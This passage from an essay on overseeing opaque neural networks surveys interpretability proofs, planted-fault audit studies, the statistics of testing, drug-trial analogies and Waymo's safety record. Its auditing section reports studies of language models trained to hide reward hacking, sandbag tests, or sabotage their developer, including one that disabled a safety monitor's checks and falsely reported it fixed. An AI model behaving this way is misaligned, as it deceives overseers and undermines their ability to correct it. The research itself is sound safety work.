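The networks solved the task by giving the most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof can use this by checking, for pairs of numbers, that the larger one gets more attention. There are only 64², or 4,096, pairs. The proof then calculates the most that the other numbers in the list could disturb the result. If the largest number's advantage exceeds that disturbance, the network's answer must be right, and counting the lists where this holds gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy.

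A network may be right on nearly every list, but a short proof guarantees a lower accuracy because it uses worst-case assumptions for every part of the computation it leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and the more faithful that understanding was, the better the guarantee. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee can therefore be used to measure understanding without relying on anyone finding an explanation convincing.

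The proofs covered networks with a single layer and a single attention head, the part that determines which earlier inputs the network draws on. The main obstacle to extending them to larger networks is numerical noise. Each part of a network adds small deviations with no pattern, and since a proof can't describe them briefly, it has to allow for the possibility that they all push in the worst direction. Over many layers, these allowances would soon make the guarantee too weak to be useful. A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest number in a list but not for writing a good summary of a witness statement.

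Holistic governance does not need proofs of this kind. It uses evidence about a network's workings alongside tests and monitoring, so for most purposes it is enough that the methods find some faults that testing would miss. If tests miss 20 faults out of 100 and inspecting the network catches half of those, 10 remain. If inspection misses the same faults as testing, all 20 remain, but the overseer has become more confident in the network.

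Tests cannot settle some questions even in principle, such as whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. To answer these, an overseer has to rule out a class of faults by looking inside the network, and no one has yet shown that this is possible for a large one. At the end of 2026, Premise 2 is therefore still true if it means that no method can make a deep network transparent, but false if it means that looking inside adds nothing to what an overseer can learn from tests.

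## Whether explanation methods help auditors find faults

When an explanation suggests that a network relies on the wrong thing, there is usually no known answer to check it against. Researchers can create one by training a model to have a specific flaw, such as judging an X-ray by the hospital's label, and giving it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. The auditors are scored on whether they name that flaw, however convincing the explanation. Comparing their success with that of auditors who search for the same flaw without the explanation tool shows how much the tool helps. Including some sound models shows how often the tool raises false alarms.

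These studies are the most direct evidence on premise 2 (that explanation methods will not remove opacity in time). They test only whether a tool leads someone to the fault, which is easier to achieve than transparency.

### Shortcuts and triggers in image networks

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays. In one version, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, so the network learned to rely on the tag. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag, pattern or blur to other images changed its answer to the category paired with it in training more than 85 per cent of the time.

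The tests covered saliency maps, a method that measures the network's reliance on concepts the user names, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on an answer. On images with a tag, the saliency maps highlighted the tag whether the network relied on it or, being sound, ignored it. The maps for sound networks had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to a map showing only the tag, on a scale where two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. A blurred background was hard to detect with any of the saliency methods.

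The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge networks that identify dog breeds. Each person rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. People who had not been warned about misleading signals gave a faulty network a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the network. People who saw the ranking of training images also gave the sound network a median of 3. Only people who had been warned and used the concept method rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2.

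Someone who already suspects the tag can more simply paste it onto other images and see whether the answers change. The researchers first used this test to establish that their networks were faulty. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure of success and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal faults nobody suspected.

A fault is harder to find by testing if it appears only when an image contains something unusual. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such faults in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network label it "bullfrog", a fork could change the label to "cicada", and redrawing a picture in the texture of elephant skin changed it to "ice cream". The network's accuracy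 on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have shown little sign of the faults.

Sixteen saliency methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating a trigger, even on images that contained one. The researchers had more success with tools that create an image from scratch, adjusting it until the network gives a chosen answer. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. People did much better than that with the best tools, but no tool led them to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for triggers based on style. People did slightly better with pictures from all nine tools together than with those from any single tool.

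These tools gave people information that ordinary photographs could not, since such photographs rarely have an emoji pasted on them. But the researchers had applied the tools to the category with the fault and then given people a list that included the answer, and a real auditor would have neither form of help.

### Asking the model or looking inside

An auditor can ask a language model about a fault. If the model's answers reveal it, a study may credit a tool that examines the model's internals with a discovery that questioning alone could have made. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish discoveries made with such tools from those made by questioning the model. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of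 the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to state a false rule, and a third had no training in explaining themselves.

In one experiment, an AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the other 90. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs did not reliably help.

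Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X. The auditor already has the earlier decisions D and the model's account of itself V, and then receives the tool's output W. The best accuracy the auditor can reach rises by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the amount of information that W gives about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries about 0.69 nats. If the tool adds 0.005 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If it only repeats what the model has already admitted, it adds zero, even if it describes the network's workings perfectly.

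### Hidden behaviours in language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores in ways its developers did not intend (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective. That count does not show how much each tool contributed, and the same people cannot repeat the audit once they know the answer.

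AI agents make it possible to run such experiments many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that succeeded at a hidden-goal challenge previously given to human teams. In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by checking the model's behaviour. The example does not show whether the agent would have formed the same suspicion through conversation alone.

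Sheshadri and colleagues measured this on a larger scale. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, a preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. The training used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

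An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any of them was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The three best tools needed no access to the model's parameters or activations. Each used a second model to write many varied prompts, and then made the audited model do one of three things:

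- continue a piece of raw text (58.0 per cent success)
- write the user's next message (53.2 per cent)
- finish an answer that the auditor had begun (51.6 per cent)

The agent also tried five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. Their average effect, compared with ordinary conversation, depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
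|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

A tool can lower the success rate by sending the agent after false leads. One white-box tool pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the model then often produced false confessions of misbehaviour. The agent also failed to use good leads. One model had a hidden tendency to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contest formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, so these figures are not an upper limit on how much the tools could help.

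Individual cases are more informative than the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and ordinary conversation exposed this bias in only 1 of 16 audits. Two white-box tools did better, with sparse autoencoders exposing it in 8 audits and activation oracles in 14, but two of the black-box tools each exposed it in 15. No white-box tool helped to find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent made the models write the user's messages, they invented users from Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

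### Underperformance and sabotage

A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other team put 160 hours of work into identifying those two by reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying linear probes. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging.

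The probes correctly identified one of the sandbaggers and were more informative than the black-box methods, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. In a second round of 80 hours, the auditors could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

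Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. They ran it on three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that they had not. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it was fixed.

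An AI agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor correctly identified the three saboteurs among the five models, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of them and below 50 per cent for the other models. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The incriminating conversations from the other two saboteurs were among thousands of less serious ones, and the auditor found them by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

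The auditor relied on transcripts, including some of the models' written reasoning, and not on activations. Testing was enough here, with a person to interpret the results. But nobody had trained these models to hide their sabotage, and some of their reasoning contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage the company. Treutlein and colleagues expect models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. How well the faults were concealed probably explains more of the difference between five correct answers here and one in the sandbagging study than the auditors' methods do.

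### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that develop by accident. In the image study, Casper and colleagues note that planting usually creates a strong link between a trigger and a response, so real debugging may be much harder. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be more spread out. Some planted faults also have many symptoms, which gives an auditor many chances to notice one. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a model whose hidden motivation caused dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips.

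Karvonen and colleagues give the objection some support, since the tools that had helped with planted faults did not help their agents predict natural behaviour, even after an AI agent had spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings. But predicting how an edit will change an answer is a different task from searching for a hidden objective, so the difference between planted and natural behaviour may not be the only reason the tools didn't help.

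The bias can also go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a fault can damage the rest of the model. In general conversation, 80 of the models from the car-buying study and similar tasks scored only about 86 per cent as well as the original model. The researchers then retrained the models with the same rules but a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities improved, the better the logit lens, a tool that converts a layer's activations into words, tended to become at recovering the rule. Among 19 models from another collection, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

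Some failures of internal tools may therefore be due to damaged models. Other ways of planting a fault leave traces in the activations that make it unrealistically easy to find. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an altered model's conversation, reasoning and activations still closely resemble the original's before using it to judge a tool. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models may have been harder to detect than accidental sandbaggers, because a team had trained them to fool the auditors. The success rates in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how many natural faults an auditor would find. The comparisons between tools are more useful, though they can also change depending on how the fault was planted.

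### How much access auditors need

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that companies should let auditors see more than a model's outputs. They distinguish four levels of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor can send inputs and read the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also gets limited internal information, such as some of the activations.
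- **White-box:** the auditor can see all the parameters and activations, and can retrain the model.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor can see how the developer made and uses the model, including training data, documentation and internal test results.

A black-box auditor cannot try every possible input, so they learn only about the ones they think to test. A developer who knows the questions in advance can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When the model fails a test, the auditor has little to help them find the cause. With white-box access, the auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or retrain it to bring out abilities that the developer had suppressed. Access to the training data lets the auditor trace a fault to its source.

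Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of this. If no classifier could tell a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to the user's politics. But a simple classifier may miss information that the network stores in a complicated way.

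*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the advantages of black-box access. The same methods work on any model, the results describe what the system does, and there is less risk of a leak. But it calls this access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box methods through an interface that does not let them copy the parameters, or work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

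Auditors can use greater access to a model without explaining how it works. An auditor who uses gradients to find a bad input, or retrains a model to see what it can do, still judges the model by its behaviour. In the sandbagging study, retraining was the most effective detection method, although it did not show how the models worked. Even the best black-box tools in AuditBench required control over the conversation's format, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. The planted-fault studies therefore make a stronger case for giving testers more access than for relying on explanations. Someone who thinks testing must take over can accept most of what Casper and colleagues recommend.

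### When most alarms are false

Planted-fault studies usually contain a large share of faulty models, but serious faults may be rare in practice. Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 models, of which 2 per cent are faulty, using a detector that catches 90 per cent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
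| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 per cent, are correct. If two models in five were faulty, as in the sandbagging study, 92 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector is still useful when faults are rare, because only 2 of the 933 models it clears are faulty. But a regulator who banned every flagged model would ban nearly three sound models for each faulty one.

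The obvious remedy is to check the 67 flagged models again with another method. If the second method has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag about 16 of the 18 faulty models and 2 or 3 of the 49 sound ones. About 87 per cent of the models still flagged will then be faulty. But if whatever caused the first method to flag the 49 sound models has the same effect on the second, the second check will clear none of them.

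### Why independence decides what explanation adds

The same problem affects the faults that both methods miss. Suppose that tests miss 20 per cent of faulty models and internal inspection misses 30 per cent. The share that gets past both is

P(tests miss) × P(inspection misses, given that tests missed)

If tests miss 20 per cent of faults, inspection misses 30 per cent, and their errors are independent, an overseer who uses both misses 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent. If inspection misses every fault that tests miss, the overseer still misses 20 per cent. The overseer misses less than 6 per cent if inspection is especially good at finding the faults that tests miss.

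A tool's overall success rate is therefore a poor measure of its value to someone who already runs tests. If an inspection method found only 20 per cent of faults, but these included every fault that tests miss, the two together would find them all. In AuditBench, the white-box tools that exposed the bias against AI regulation mostly found what better prompts could also find, and they did not help detect the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers.

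The two methods probably share errors partly because they often depend on the same inputs. Three of the five white-box tools in AuditBench read activations from 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only with certain users and none of the prompts involves such a user, the activations may show no more sign of it than the answers do. Both methods can also be limited when auditors don't know what to look for, as happened with people shown explanations of a dog-breed network.

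The 6 per cent figure also assumes that the overseer acts when either method raises an alarm. If each method wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound models, and these errors are also independent, this rule would wrongly flag almost 10 per cent of sound models. Acting only when both methods raise an alarm would reduce this to 0.25 per cent, but the overseer would then miss 44 per cent of the faulty models, because only 56 per cent (0.8 × 0.7) would trigger both alarms. An auditor who follows up an internal lead by questioning the model, and drops the lead if the model's behaviour doesn't confirm it, is close to requiring both alarms.

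None of these studies measures how often inspection catches natural faults that good tests have missed. Premise 2 therefore holds in the form that matters for choosing between testing and explanation. As of the end of 2026, explanation methods have given auditors useful leads, but nobody has shown that they can replace tests.

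## How much assurance testing can give

Since explanation methods cannot replace tests, much depends on premise 3, that testing can give enough assurance without understanding. The best support comes from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments nobody could explain.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, Scherer (2017) concludes that not knowing how an AI system works is no reason to ban it, provided that its developers first test it rigorously, as drug companies must. Doctors have often used treatments they could not explain. Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, nearly a century before anyone discovered viruses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

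Some defenders of opaque medical AI go further and point out that explanations have a poor record in medicine. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to protect them from it, but stopped the trial early because more of them developed the disease and died than in the placebo group. A regulator who preferred well-explained treatments to well-tested ones would have harmed patients. On this view, so would one who prefers a readable diagnostic program to an opaque one that misses fewer tumours.

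A well-known case seems to count against relying on testing. A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care, which lowers their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of testing reply that the network was right about who would die under the usual care. It would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needs care, and nobody had validated it for that. They would approve a model only for the exact task on which it has proved accurate, as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. This reply is sound, but someone still has to notice that predicting who will die under the usual care is different from deciding who needs care, and a readable model makes that easier.

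The argument also applies only to fields where people know little about causes. Engineers can calculate from the properties of steel whether a bridge will stand, so a town has no reason to accept a bridge on test results alone.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that sacrificing accuracy for readability is a "lethal prejudice". It replies that clinicians may prefer readable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them, since a program helps only if doctors use it. Suppose that doctors working alone are right in 80 per cent of cases, an opaque program in 90 per cent and a readable one in 86 per cent. If doctors follow the opaque program half the time, at random, and the readable one always, they will be right in 85 per cent of cases with the opaque program and 86 per cent with the readable one. A trial could measure whether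 doctors behave like this. This reply is therefore a reason to test a program together with its users.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give a philosophical defence of trusting opaque programs. They developed this defence for computer simulations, most of which have far too many steps for anyone to access and check them all.

Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of knowledge called process reliabilism. On that theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. For example, people can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. A researcher can likewise trust a simulation without following its steps, if there are grounds for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four such grounds:

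- **Verification and validation:** the program solves its equations correctly, and its results fit the part of the world it represents.
- **Robustness analysis:** the results hold up when researchers vary the model or its assumptions.
- **History:** similar simulations have succeeded or failed in the past.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists built the simulation and can judge its results.

A good record is therefore only one of the grounds. Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms in general, offering it as an alternative to justifying them by transparency. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) uses the theory to argue that reliability gives people reason to trust the results of medical AI.

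Deep networks fit the theory less well than simulations do. Scientists usually derive a simulation's equations from a theory of its subject, so experts can criticise the equations and engineers can check the code against them. Nobody writes such equations for a deep network, so assurance depends more on tests and on the network's record.

It may also be unclear which record counts. If a lender retrains its credit network every month, the lender's networks as a group have a long record, but it may not apply to the current version, which has been in use for only a few weeks.

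### What a drug trial has that a model test lacks

Drug trials are informative because of their design. Everyone in the treatment group gets the same product. Researchers set written criteria for who can take part, so doctors know which patients the result applies to. They assign the drug at random, so other differences between the groups are due to chance, and a large enough difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. They follow the patients long enough to see whether they recover or suffer harm.

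A network that looks for one disease in eye scans can meet all these conditions. The developer can freeze the version, and a hospital can limit it to adults with diabetes, assign patients to it at random and check later who lost their sight. A general-purpose language model that its developer often updates is very different:

| Condition | Drug | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed product | The same molecule in known doses | The developer keeps changing the model, its standing instructions and its tools |
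| Defined population | Patients who meet written criteria | Anyone, asking about almost anything |
| Randomisation | Chance decides who gets the drug | Possible, since a company can give different versions to random groups of users |
| Follow-up | Researchers record patients' health | The company sees the conversation, but seldom what came of the advice |

Randomisation is the easiest of these to supply, but it needs an outcome to compare. Drug trials can use survival, but the quality of a witness statement summary is harder to define. Some language models can also detect when they are being tested, which a drug can't do.

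Scherer compares AI with drugs but doubts that a regime like the US Food and Drug Administration's would be practical or effective for AI. He expects courts to demand more testing instead. He also warns that long, costly tests favour large companies, as they have in the drug industry.

### What a clean test record proves

Even a well-designed trial can miss a rare side effect. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the drug might still cause it in one patient in 1,000. The same calculation applies to any series of tests without a failure.

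Let p be the chance that a model fails on a single use. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p rises. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table shows how many failures the limit allows if people use the model a million times a day.

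| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 3 |

The true failure rate could be well below this limit, or even zero, but 10,000 tests without a failure are not enough on their own to rule out 300 failures a day.

If one test fails, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the fault, the other 9,999 results describe the old model. The count starts again from zero after a repair or any other update, unless there is a good reason to think the change affected nothing else.

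The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, the model may pass or fail all the versions of a question together. In the worst case the prompts count as only 100 independent tests, and the limit is about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

It also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose that 1 per cent of real uses are of a kind missing from the tests, such as questions in a language that no tester speaks. The model could fail on all of them, so the upper limit on its failure rate in real use would be just over 1 per cent, however many tests it passes. An attacker makes this worse by choosing inputs that are likely to cause failures. Even if ordinary users would meet a fault only once in a million uses, its rarity offers little protection against someone who is looking for it.

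Finally, the formula assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they miss one in five, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. Software can run three million tests, enough to show a failure rate below one in a million, but a person or a program has to judge each answer. A person taking five minutes per answer would need 250,000 hours. A program can check arithmetic instantly, but using another model to judge medical advice introduces that model's errors.

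### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software. A common target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 340 years for a thousand running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also examined two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but this still required too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both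 fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But testers would also need an impractical amount of evidence to establish that the failures are independent. Independence is also doubtful when two neural networks check each other, since networks trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a person should believe after a program has run without failing. If the person starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. To be confident about a much longer period, the person would need other strong evidence before the test began. For ordinary software,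 that evidence might come from a simple design that experts have checked, but a deep network offers much less of it.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims about software reliability. Ashmore (2014) is a little more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but thinks doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

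### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars are a good test of premise 3 because they rely heavily on neural networks and the outcomes are easy to count. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. Kalra and Paddock published this estimate in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

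Ten years later, one company has covered almost that distance, mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
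| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Luck is very unlikely to explain these differences. With three serious crashes on record, the 95 per cent upper limit for the same distance is about eight, still far below 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as the company's figure. The institute decided for itself which crashes to count, but it relied on companies' crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

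The record gives much less assurance about deaths. Waymo does not report a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one. The required 275 million miles would also have to be free of deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. That requirement is based on the human death rate on all American roads, including freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Quartz (2026) reports a similar reservation from analysts, that the data come only from urban roads mapped in advance.

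Small samples can also mislead. The IIHS researchers found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin, where it had only recently started, was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's later figures for the city show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles. The two studies counted different kinds of crashes, but the earlier result was probably too uncertain to show whether Waymo crashed more or less often than human drivers.

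The record also combines many versions of the software, so today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises this problem in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo replies that researchers have long pooled versions when they study safety technology, and that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each.

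Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough by preparing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence about the vehicle's design, its driving and how the company operates it. It does not use the record for this decision. The record, the best available for any driverless system, is therefore a check on a wider assurance process and does not show that testing alone was enough.

### Construction zones on the freeway

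On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The department's reason, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

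Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. These incidents would therefore not add to a count of crashes, even if the company's comparison included freeways. They are warnings of a possible crash, and regulators can act on them before one happens.

A large test can include very few trials under rare conditions. Suppose that a car meets a construction closure once in 10,000 freeway trips. If a fleet completes 30,000 trips without a fault, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.01 per cent for trips in general. But the fleet has met only about three closures, so the upper limit for closures is 63 per cent.

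Testers can get around this by staging many closures on a track or in a simulator, if they know that closures are a problem. Waymo knew this from similar incidents in May, which had led to an earlier suspension and corrective changes. Sataua reports that freeway rides returned gradually from late July, but the cars entered construction zones again within a few months. Any tests the company ran on its changes did not match the closures the cars later met.

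### Proofs that cover every input

In formal verification, a program tries to prove that an exact statement about a network's behaviour holds for every input in a given range. Unlike testing, this doesn't rely on a sample of inputs, but it can also give assurance without anyone understanding what the network's units mean.

The two-unit credit network from the first section shows how it works. Its risk score is 2A − 3B, where A = max(0, u − m) and B = max(0, u + m − 1), with u for credit use and m for job history. Take every applicant with u between 0.5 and 0.6 and m between 0.1 and 0.2:

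1. The difference u − m lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so A does too.
2. The sum u + m − 1 lies between −0.4 and −0.2, so B is always zero.
3. The risk score therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.0.

If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5, it will refuse every such applicant. Three lines of arithmetic prove this for infinitely many cases, which no finite number of tests could do.

The method becomes less precise when some units raise the score and others lower it. If u and m both lie between 0.6 and 0.8, A is at most 0.2 and B is at least 0.2, so the method calculates that the score can't exceed 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. But no applicant has A = 0.2 and B = 0.2 at once, and the true maximum is −0.6. Such gaps grow from layer to layer, as they do in proofs based on a network's mechanism. Better tools split the range into smaller pieces or track how the units depend on each other, which takes far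 more computation.

In 2017 researchers used such a tool on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units. They proved, for example, that a network would raise no alarm if the other aircraft was far enough away. Later tools have handled image networks with millions of parameters, mostly to show that very small changes to the pixels of one picture cannot change how the network classifies it. Each picture needs its own proof, and the proof does not show that the classification is right. Even these image networks are far smaller than the language models in general use.

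Johnson and Butler warned in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed for it. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those who want the highest accuracy have little reason to. Verification also requires an exact statement of what is to be proved. A lender could ask for a proof that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision, although other facts, such as occupation, might still act as proxies for sex. Open-ended tasks such as writing summaries are again out of reach.

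### Where testing alone is persuasive

Whether a clean test record is enough depends on how many informative trials are possible, how serious a failure would be, and whether the system and its use will stay the same.

| System | Informative trials | Cost of a failure | Stability | Is testing alone persuasive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Millions a day | Trivial | Changes often, but users soon reveal errors | Yes |
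| Screening eye scans for one disease | Thousands of scans with known diagnoses | Serious | The developer can freeze the version | Mostly, for the patients and cameras in the trial |
| Credit scoring | Many past loans, but no outcomes for refused applicants | Serious for the applicant | The economy and the applicants change | For average accuracy among borrowers like those in the records |
| Robotaxis on city streets | Hundreds of millions of miles | Up to several deaths | Frequent updates | For injury crashes, but not yet for deaths |
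| Aircraft control | Far too few hours | Hundreds of deaths | Very stable | No |
| General-purpose language model | Many, but hard to judge | From trivial to extreme | Frequent updates and open-ended use | Only for narrow tasks with answers that people can check |

Premise 3 is therefore true of some deep networks and false of others, and how an organisation uses a network can affect whether it holds. A police force could use a language model only to transcribe recorded interviews, keep the same version for a year, and have officers compare a random sample of transcripts with the recordings. It could count the errors and put a limit on their rate. If the force let the same model decide which witnesses to interview again, it would have no recording to compare the answers with.

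## When test results do not carry over to use

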